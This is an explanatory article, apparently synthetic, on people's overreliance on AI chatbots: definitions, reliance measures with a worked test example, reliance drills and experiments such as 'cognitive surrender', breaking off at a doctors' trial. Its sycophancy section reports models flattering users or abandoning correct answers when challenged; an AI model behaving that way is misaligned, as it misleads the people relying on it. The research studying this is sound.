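# Overreliance on AI systems by individuals, and whether it is a safety concern

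## Reliance, trust, dependence and related notions

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system more than its abilities warrant, typically by accepting a wrong output or by delegating a decision one should have made oneself. Engineers and psychologists studied the problem in pilots, ships' crews and plant operators well before chatbots existed. It has since become part of everyday life with large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use to generate text in reply to almost any request.

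Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a supermarket cold remedy with his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot gives a polite, well-organised reply that wrongly says the combination is safe. He takes both and falls ill. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mistake by lawyers, who submitted a court brief with citations from a language model without knowing that six of the cited cases did not exist.

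Nobody attacked the system in either case, the system pursued no aim of its own, and the damage was limited to a few people. Researchers have not settled whether such cases are a matter for AI safety, the research field that deals with harms from AI systems, or for pharmacists, bar associations and common sense. One reason is that, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?*, researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field. The word "overreliance" adds to the confusion because people use it for a feeling of confidence, a habit, a lost skill and an attachment to a companion app.

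### Reliance and trust

A person relies on an AI system when they act on its output or give it a task. Trust is an attitude of confidence in the system. The man with the tablets did not rely on the chatbot until he swallowed them, even if he already felt reassured.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It uses a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Other factors can therefore keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a control system and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

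With chatbots, reliance without trust is at least as common as trust without reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and exploring what a system can do among the reasons people rely on it, whatever they think of its quality. An office worker who considers a chatbot's summaries sloppy may still paste one into a report to meet a deadline. If the summary is wrong, she has overrelied, but telling her to trust the chatbot less would not have helped because she already didn't trust it.

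Because people's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it, a survey about trust is a poor guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, therefore recorded separately how often participants chose the system's predictions and how willing they felt to rely on it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, also treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, but it blurs reliance with dependence by defining overreliance as excessive dependence at the expense of one's own capabilities. This definition includes a long-term loss that a single bad decision need not involve.

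### Use, misuse and disuse

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished between the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use is when a human operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is underreliance, where operators neglect automation that would have helped.

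Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew them into a crash. In an example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

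Operators often have good reason for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace it commonly to false alarms, which occur when designers don't account for how rare the dangerous condition is. If an alarm is tuned never to miss a one-in-a-million fault, nearly all of its alerts will be false, and a crew that has learned this will ignore the real one. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can promote misuse and disuse by operators. The idea of overreliance therefore included, from the start, the suggestion that the operator may not be the only one at fault.

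The remedy for overreliance is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is good and rejecting it when it is not. Telling people to rely less on AI across the board would only replace overreliance with underreliance, where they reject good output.

### Automation bias and sycophancy

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can be seen only when the suggestion and the other evidence conflict. A doctor shows the bias if her own examination points to one illness but she records another because an AI system suggested it. A tourist who follows a chatbot's directions through an unfamiliar city may be careless and may get lost, but this isn't automation bias, because she had no competing evidence. Automation bias is one cause of overreliance, along with haste and lack of knowledge.

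Unlike automation bias, which is a tendency of people, sycophancy is a tendency of models to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's Microsoft review of about 50 papers, gives the example of a user who asks where the Taj Mahal is, gets the right location, and types "Are you sure?" The model apologizes and says the Taj Mahal is in Australia. The review also cites an experiment in which more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched the views that users had described when introducing themselves. This result is harder to interpret, because few philosophical questions have an agreed answer against which to measure a loss of accuracy.

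The lawyers' six invented cases are a different fault from sycophancy, because nothing suggests that the false citations echoed an opinion the lawyers held. It is also not sycophancy when a model's output agrees with a user who happens to be right.

People's tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and the machine's tendency to agree with its user can reinforce each other. The user then gets their own opinion back with what looks like independent support. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that users may take sycophantic output as definitive, particularly when it fits what they already believe.

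### Dependence and emotional reliance

Overreliance can occur in a single act, whereas dependence is a lasting pattern in which a person comes to need an AI system for things they could otherwise do. A translator who could once draft letters unaided, but now puts off writing them whenever the chatbot is offline, has become dependent. A blind man who needs an AI system to read the labels on his medicine is not dependent in this sense, because he could not otherwise read them.

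Dependence is not always harmful. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners. Most described what the researchers call functional dependence, in which AI tools become part of routine work because they save time. Many turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, though they still checked its output. The researchers read this as consistent with overreliance, which seems too strong, because a developer who verifies code before using it is not accepting wrong output, however often she asks a model for code. The researchers treat addiction as a more extreme pattern of compulsive use despite bad consequences, and respondents reported little that resembled it. The survey was exploratory and relied on self-reports, so it shows how practitioners experience these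 patterns but not how common they are.

Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort or companionship to a degree that may displace other people or harm wellbeing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, uses a scale for this kind of attachment that helps show where emotional reliance begins. At the mild end, a user enjoys pleasant routines with the chatbot but keeps an independent sense of worth, which is not yet emotional reliance. Further up, the chatbot has begun to substitute for a relationship, and the study's sample phrase is "you understand me better than anyone". At the top, the user no longer knows who they are without the chatbot.

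Emotional reliance can reach any point on that scale without the chatbot giving a wrong answer, whereas in the case of the tablets a pharmacist could have pointed to the error. The overall pattern of a companion chatbot's responses may be harmful even if each sentence is harmless.

### Deskilling and situational disempowerment

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Ibrahim and colleagues list the gradual loss of doctors' diagnostic abilities as a long-term risk of AI in hospitals. Someone who never learned to program and has a chatbot write a small script has not lost a skill, though they may have missed a chance to learn one.

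Sharma and colleagues do not think losing a skill is bad in itself, and they distinguish it from what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act at odds with their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or the person might know the facts but, under pressure they did not notice, come to believe that economic need should override the forest, though this is not what they care about. Or they might know the facts and their own values but, being short of time, have the chatbot draft their public comment, which then misstates their position.

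In that last variant the person could still have written the comment, so they were disempowered without losing any skill. Conversely, people who once steered by the stars and now use GPS have lost a skill, but Sharma and colleagues do not count them as disempowered, because they still know where they are and go where they want to go. On this account, deskilling disempowers people only when the lost skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately, judging by their own values, or acting on those values.

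That condition is less reassuring than the example suggests, because whether a skill is integral to accurate perception depends on whether its replacement is working. Losing a skill to a machine is harmless as long as the machine works or somebody notices when it doesn't. The crew of the Royal Majesty were wrong about their ship's position for 24 hours, and any independent way of checking it, including by the stars, would have corrected the error.

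### Deference to experts

Deference is not harmful in itself. If the man with the tablets had phoned a pharmacist, he would also have acted on an answer he could not check, and nobody would have blamed him. Sharma and colleagues point to children who defer to their parents and patients who treat a doctor as an authority. The doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes what the patient understands about their own body, which creates a potential for disempowerment. But the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor's actions depart from what the patient considers to be in their own best interest.

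The philosopher John Hardwig went further and argued that reason often requires deference. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he considers a layman, B, who believes a proposition p because an expert, A, believes it. B has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its merits and may not even understand it. But B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are odd because they show only that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, and add nothing to the case for p. Hardwig nonetheless holds that B's belief is rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would become. A person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".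 The philosopher Linda Zagzebski later argued that believing on authority does not even sacrifice autonomy, since a person who governs their own mind conscientiously will see that they ought to do it.

Hardwig conceded that deference to experts has limits. When experts disagree, the layman may have to suspend belief, and when nobody can tell who the experts are, rational deference is impossible. A layman may also refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has an interest in the outcome or is not acting in good faith. A chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

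These limits apply to chatbots. The lawyers' chain led to no one who had read the cases, because the cases did not exist. Hardwig also lets a layman doubt an expert who has a stake in the matter, and a system whose training rewards approval is in a similar position, like an adviser whose fee depends on keeping the client happy. But he held that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than the layman's. This favours asking a chatbot when the person has good reason, beyond how well its answers are written, to think those answers are better on that subject than their own guess.

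### What language models change

Earlier decision aids mostly did one job and gave a narrow output, such as a warning light, a heading, or a label like "benign" or "malignant". Language models produce well-written prose, and the material they invent is written in the same confident style as the rest. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of the output as signs of its accuracy, because checking a long answer is tiring.

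The same chatbot also answers questions on every subject. Lee and See noted that trust works best when it is specific, so that an operator trusts one function of a machine and doubts another. A chatbot gives users little basis for such distinctions, because it looks the same when answering a question about blood pressure as it did when giving them a sound recipe. Its signals of uncertainty are also weak. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues judged that models could not yet reliably express how likely they were to be wrong.

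Language models also differ from autopilots in that they are trained partly to give answers people like. Developers have commonly asked people which of a model's answers they prefer, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions as the reward when training the first. Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback remains central, although developers now add other methods. They also note that this feedback can encourage sycophancy and mostly captures what people like in the short term.

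### Two conceptions of AI safety

On the broad conception, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, AI safety covers all work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, the field includes research on biased algorithms and leaked private data as well as on AI-assisted terrorism.

On the catastrophic conception, AI safety is only or mainly about harm on a very large scale, especially from future systems. Examples include bioterrorism, autonomous warfare, and harm caused by AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

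## When reliance becomes overreliance, and how it is measured

On either conception of AI safety, researchers need a way to distinguish overreliance from sensible use before they can test whether it causes harm. The man with the blood-pressure tablets clearly went wrong, but his mistake may have been acting on a false answer, asking a chatbot the kind of question that chatbots are not good enough at, or ignoring the leaflet in the box, which gave him reason to doubt the answer. Researchers have built a definition of overreliance on each of these ideas, so the same behaviour can count as overreliance under one definition but not another.

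### Three definitions

Under the outcome definition, a person overrelies when they accept a wrong output. The corresponding ideal is appropriate reliance, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) defines it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that ten measured reliance in roughly this way. The outcome definition is easy to apply wherever there is an answer key, but whether a person counts as overrelying can depend on facts they had no way of knowing.

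Under the capability definition, a person overrelies on a system when they rely on it for more than it can do well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper discussed above, adopts this definition for language models. Suppose a chatbot is poor at questions about drug interactions, and a woman follows its advice on one that happens to be correct. She has overrelied on it under the capability definition, but not under the outcome definition. The paper's version also depends partly on outcomes, because it includes accepting incorrect outputs. Applying it requires someone to know how good the system is at the task, and users seldom do.

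The third approach comes from decision theory. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, ask what a rational person would have done with the same information. In a single decision, someone goes wrong by following the AI when the information available favoured their own answer. The formal definition is about rates. A person's reliance level is the probability that they choose the AI's answer, given that it differs from their own:

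reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

Guo and colleagues compare this level of reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person who relies on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker overrelies, and one who relies on it less underrelies. Because the framework includes payoffs, it also accounts for how bad a mistake was, which the outcome definition does not. For example, someone who follows the AI when it was slightly less likely to be right than they were loses little expected payoff.

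### Good and bad output, accepted and rejected

Most experiments start from a table with four cells.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is good** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is bad** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table leaves out what the person would have answered without the AI. Adding this turns four cases into eight, and researchers do not agree on what to call them. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer, sees a correct one from the AI and adopts it. Most researchers call this appropriate reliance. But Cabitza and colleagues, whose scheme tracks how far technology dominates its users, call it "beneficial over-reliance", as Raees and Papangelis show. Readers comparing overreliance figures from two papers therefore need to check that both use the same definition.

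### A worked example

Suppose a person takes a test of 100 multiple-choice questions. She writes down her own answer to each, then sees the AI's answer and may change hers. When she and the AI are both wrong, assume that they chose different wrong options and she keeps hers.

| Who is right at first | Questions | What she does | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the shared answer | 50 |
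| Only the AI | 30 | Switches to the AI's answer on 24 | 24 |
| Only the person | 10 | Keeps her own answer on 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her own wrong answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **76** |

She would have scored 60 alone, 80 by always following the AI, and 90 with perfect discrimination, which means picking the right answer whenever either of them had it.

On the outcome definition, she overrelied eight times and underrelied six times. Although her main fault therefore seems to be trusting the AI too much, always accepting its answer would have raised her score by four points, even with 20 wrong answers accepted instead of eight. If she had instead been more sceptical in general and switched half as often, on 12 of the 30 questions and 4 of the 10, she would have overrelied only four times, but her score would have fallen from 76 to 68.

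Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published research. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. But researchers who apply the outcome definition often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person relied on it too much. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes a related criticism, that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

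### Measures of reliance

Researchers use several measures, and most of them can be worked out for the test above.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's / all answers | 82/100 = 82% |
| Switch fraction | answers switched to the AI's / initial disagreements | 32/50 = 64% |
| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) | Needs numerical answers |
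| Relative AI reliance | switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / cases where only the AI was right | 24/30 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept against the AI's wrong one / cases where only the person was right | 2/10 = 20% |

The agreement rate is the crudest measure. Of the 82 matching answers, 50 match because the person and the AI had the same answer from the start, so she would have scored 50% without looking at the AI's answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's view of their own competence affects reliance, therefore measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, which it treats as the only clear signal.

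The switch fraction has the same restriction, but it does not distinguish good switches from bad ones. With the same switch fraction of 64%, the person in the example could have scored anywhere from 62 to 90, depending on which 32 answers she changed.

Weight of advice is suited to numerical estimates. If a tenant guesses that a flat should cost £800 a month, the AI suggests £1,200 and the tenant settles on £1,100, the weight is (1,100 − 800) / (1,200 − 800) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the tenant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The weight is the same whether the fair rent is £1,150 or £750, so it measures how much the advice changed the estimate, not whether it improved it. It is also undefined when the advice equals the first guess. The version in Campagner (2026) uses absolute values, so a tenant who reacted against the advice and dropped to £500 would also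 get 0.75.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two relative measures. Both exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct AI advice that people accepted when their own first answer was wrong, and relative self-reliance is the share of incorrect AI advice that they rejected when their first answer was right.

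The two percentages have to be read together, because someone who always follows the AI gets 100% and 0%, while someone who never does gets 0% and 100%. The person in the example, with 80% and 20%, behaves much like someone who switches to the AI's answer four times out of five, whether that answer is right or wrong. She would need high percentages on both measures to show that she can tell good advice from bad.

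Schemmer and colleagues also work out when a person adds anything to the AI. The person's contribution is the bad advice they resist, and their cost is the good advice they refuse. As long as nothing changes where the two agreed, the pair beats the AI alone only if

relative self-reliance × cases where only the person was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI was right

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 0.2 × 30 = 6. She corrects two of the AI's wrong answers but replaces six of its right answers with wrong ones, so she scores four points below the AI's 80.

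An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at catching the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%).

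Even a plain "rate of overreliance" depends on the denominator. The eight bad switches in the example are 8% of all questions, 16% of the 50 disagreements (the denominator in Raees and Papangelis's formula), 40% of the AI's 20 wrong answers, and 80% of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong. A headline could use any of these four figures to describe the same behaviour.

The relative measures also have a practical drawback. They require people to answer before seeing the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the task, because someone who has committed to an answer may stick to it. Most people don't write down an answer before using a chatbot, so these experiments may understate how readily people accept wrong output in ordinary use.

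### Relying too much or at the wrong moments

The relative measures still count errors whether or not the person could have avoided them. Guo and colleagues address this by splitting the person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is what someone would lose by following the AI as often as they do, even if they chose the best occasions to follow it. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

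Suppose the questions in the example contained enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to score 90. The person followed the AI in 32 of 50 disagreements. Someone who followed it equally often, but on all 30 questions where only the AI was right and on two where neither was, would also have scored 90. Her reliance loss is therefore zero, so by this definition she did not overrely, and all 14 lost points are discrimination loss.

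Suppose the questions contained no clues about whether she or the AI was more likely to be right. The AI was right in 30 of the disagreements and she was right in 10, so the rational policy was to follow the AI every time. Her reliance level was 64% when it should have been 100%, so she underrelied. The same answers can therefore count as eight cases of overreliance, a good rate of reliance, or too little reliance, depending on the definition and on what she could have known.

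Analysts can't easily estimate what people could have known. If every case is different, fitting the ideal decision-maker to the recorded results gives it the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting estimate as an upper bound, and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

The right remedy depends on whether people follow an AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to overrely. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal rate, but this reduced their performance far less than following it on the wrong questions did. Help in spotting the questions the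 AI tended to get wrong could therefore have improved their results a lot, while a general warning to trust it less would have made little difference.

### Open-ended conversation

All these measures assume that a person starts with an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. Conversations with chatbots seldom follow this pattern. For example, a tenant who wants to complain to his landlord might ask a chatbot for an outline, dislike the tone, ask for a firmer version, keep two of its arguments, one of which misstates the law, and rewrite the rest. He had no initial answer, so switch fraction and relative reliance cannot be calculated. He gave no numerical estimate, so weight of advice cannot be calculated either. He agreed with only some of the output, so an agreement rate would depend on whether one counts words, sentences or arguments.

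Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difficulty of measuring overreliance to features of language models that earlier decision aids lacked. People use language models over many turns, so an early suggestion can shape later questions. A model's answer can also be partly right, and models have too many uses for a single standard of success. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly tested their measures on classification tasks with a fixed right answer.

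One alternative is to compare texts. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story by O. Henry, with or without an AI suggestion on the screen. They scored how similar each response was to the suggestion, including responses by people who had not seen it, which gave them a baseline for chance resemblance. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. Welzel and Vincent call this adoption and distinguish it from overreliance. The distinction is reasonable because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy beforehand, so people who borrowed from them were not accepting errors. A similarity score could show that the tenant's letter came largely from the chatbot, but not that its legal argument was false.

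Ibrahim and colleagues propose instead that a person overrelies if they rely on the model and do not achieve the outcome they wanted, which researchers might have to measure days or weeks later. This definition applies to more kinds of use, but under it bad luck can count as overreliance. For example, someone who takes sound career advice from a model and joins a firm that later goes bankrupt would have overrelied. Their suggestion to record whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions seems more promising, since users control whether they check.

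### Reliance drills

Researchers can also create the errors themselves. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. An investigator secretly makes an AI system give bad advice and watches how the user responds. Users who reject the advice pass the drill. If they accept it, the investigator flags them as potentially overreliant.

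The demonstration uses an exam question about a woman with shortness of breath and an unusual heart sound, which points to a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, typically gave this diagnosis, but after a hidden instruction to mislead the user convincingly, it diagnosed a narrowed valve instead. In a drill, medical students would see the altered answer and could report it.

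The investigator first has to choose an error that people could plausibly miss and that matters enough to make the result informative. They then weigh realism against risk. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people actually behave, but false advice in a medical emergency could kill someone. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards the investigator checks that no harm has followed, explains the exercise and, as a first step, warns those who failed. If many people fail, the organisation may need to change how it makes decisions or stop using the system.

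Drills suit conversation better than the other measures do, because the investigator knows which part of a long answer is false. A failed drill is harder to interpret, because Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following AI advice on a problem that one would solve more effectively alone. A student who has never learned about heart sounds will probably fail the drill, but he would not have solved the problem alone either, so his failure shows ignorance rather than overreliance. Hunter and colleagues therefore want investigators to plant errors that make the AI perform worse than the user normally would alone. That is feasible with experienced doctors but difficult with beginners or the general public. A user who rejects everything will always pass, so a fair drill would also have to record how people treat the AI's good answers.

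### Hard cases

Suppose a user follows a system that is right 99% of the time on questions she cannot check and could only guess at. Under the outcome definition, she overrelies on about one answer in a hundred. This seems wrong, because nothing distinguishes that answer from the others. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier work on automation, which concluded that a person who is right half the time should always rely on a machine that is 99% reliable. They add that this depends on the kind of error. If errors are random, the user can do no better than follow whichever is more accurate on average, the machine or her own judgment, but she may learn when to be careful if the errors follow a pattern, such as mistakes about children's doses.

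She is not overreliant under the decision-theoretic definition, but that definition can be too lenient because it considers only two options, her own answer and the AI's. Suppose a wrong answer about medicines would cost her the equivalent of £1,000, and calling a pharmacist would cost £5 in time and trouble. With a 1% chance of error, following the AI unchecked has an expected cost of £10, so she should call if the pharmacist can reliably catch the error. The definition also uses an ideal decision-maker who knows how accurate the system is, so it treats a user who has seen evidence of the 99% accuracy the same as one who simply likes the chatbot's tone. Only the first user meets Hardwig's condition that a layman needs good reasons to believe the expert.

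The outcome definition counts a wrong answer as overreliance even when the user would have reached it without the AI. If the person in the worked example had chosen the same wrong options as the AI on the ten questions that both missed, it would count 18 cases of overreliance instead of eight, although her score and how she treated advice she disagreed with would be the same. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they see a major ethical difference between an AI causing an error and merely sharing it. Hunter and colleagues' definition would not count those ten answers as overreliance either.

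Excluding them can miss real harm, however. The man with the tablets may have believed all along that the combination was safe, but might still have asked a pharmacist if the chatbot had not agreed with him. In that case the chatbot's answer harmed him by keeping him from asking. Sycophancy works in the same way. A model that repeats the user's opinion never creates the initial disagreement that the switch fraction, the relative measures and Guo and colleagues' reliance level all require, so these measures are badly suited to detecting overreliance on a sycophantic chatbot.

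Finally, some questions have no correct answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to give up her job to care for her father, and does what it recommends. The outcome definition applies only if the chatbot got a fact wrong, such as which benefits she could claim. Decision theory could use her own values to set the payoffs, but she may have asked because she did not know how to weigh them. That leaves the idea that some decisions are hers to make, and that she can overrely by handing one over even if the advice is reasonable.

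That is hard to measure, but perhaps not impossible. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers that share their conclusions or their values, cites earlier evidence that inconsistent AI advice can still influence moral judgements. Suppose a chatbot would have told the woman to keep her job if she had asked on another day, and she would have followed that advice just as readily. Then her decision did not depend on what she cared about, and an observer could establish this without knowing what she should have done.

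## Experiments and records of people accepting wrong AI answers

Most experimenters use questions with a known answer rather than decisions like hers. They arrange for the AI to get some of the questions wrong and count how often people accept the wrong answers.

### Cognitive surrender

In an experiment reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), people who chose to consult a chatbot on a question accepted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. Press reports have given the rates as 93% and nearly 80% without mentioning that they exclude the questions on which people didn't consult the chatbot.

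Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Each person answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the study, 121 people worked alone, while the other 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

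Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as an accountant does with a calculator. They could not observe scrutiny directly, so they inferred it from people's answers. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender if they followed the chatbot and as offloading if they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle correctly. Across all the experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

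These percentages overstate the damage, because they include people who would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. A more informative comparison is with the people who worked alone, who got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so the planted errors lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with working alone.

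That loss is an average over all the puzzles, including the many on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made a difference only when people consulted it, the planted errors reduced the number of right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). This is well below 80, but still a large effect for a chatbot that people were free to ignore.

It is less clear that these people acted unreasonably. They had no warning that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, and anyone used to getting good answers from ChatGPT had some grounds for following it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational. Their third experiment, with 450 people online, is a better test because some participants learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They also earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants rejected the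 chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither money nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

| Puzzles answered correctly | Without the chatbot | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
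| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong chatbot answers still lowered the scores of people who got money and feedback. They solved 64% of puzzles unaided but only 46% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of 19 points. People who got neither lost 12 points. The difference between those losses may be chance, because each person answered only one puzzle unaided. But the results do not support the idea that motivated people lose less when a chatbot is wrong. Motivated people do better overall because they think harder, so they also have more right answers to lose.

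Time pressure made the problem worse. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Under that limit, those who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when it was right, compared with 47% for unaided people with unlimited time. When the chatbot was wrong, they solved 12%. People under time pressure also seemed unable to tell good answers from bad ones, since they followed 67% of the right answers they saw and 72% of the wrong ones.

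The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and it did not reliably fall as people received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. People who scored higher on trust in AI were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

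All of this comes from a preprint about one type of puzzle, chosen because it fools people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but its age matters less here than usual because Shaw and Nave scripted the errors. A newer model given the same script would presumably be at least as convincing, though newer models do change how often real users encounter errors.

### What heavy reliers do

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied tasks more typical of language model use than puzzles are. They recruited 77 people at two universities, with an average age of 22, to rank items by their usefulness for survival, summarise an article and plan a trip. The participants worked with an assistant built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and had a search engine on the same screen. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods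 in the assistant's answers and measured overreliance by how much of the planted material ended up in each person's final work.

Liu and colleagues searched a browser extension's records of clicks, scrolling, typing, pasting and pauses for patterns that went with high or low overreliance. People with low overreliance read the task carefully at the start, worked more independently after checking the model's answer, and usually edited text they had pasted. Those with high overreliance skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's answer. They also moved around the page more coarsely, going to prominent, easy-to-find places.

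Some heavy reliers hesitated over a false statement, asked the model a follow-up question, and then accepted the statement anyway. This complicates Ibrahim and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could record follow-up questions as a sign of checking. Asking the same model again is a weak check, especially if the reply is a fluent defense of the first answer. Opening the search engine would be better evidence that someone was trying to check the statement.

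Liu and colleagues cannot show how common such behaviour is. They set time limits that made the model necessary, told participants to use it, and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who did not take the experiment seriously, so people who would normally write their own summaries had little chance to do so. The patterns are also correlations. People may paste whole sections because they are in a hurry, in which case blocking pasting would annoy them without making them more careful.

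### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors have more knowledge to check a chatbot's answer against than students in an experiment may have, and more reason to care whether it is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

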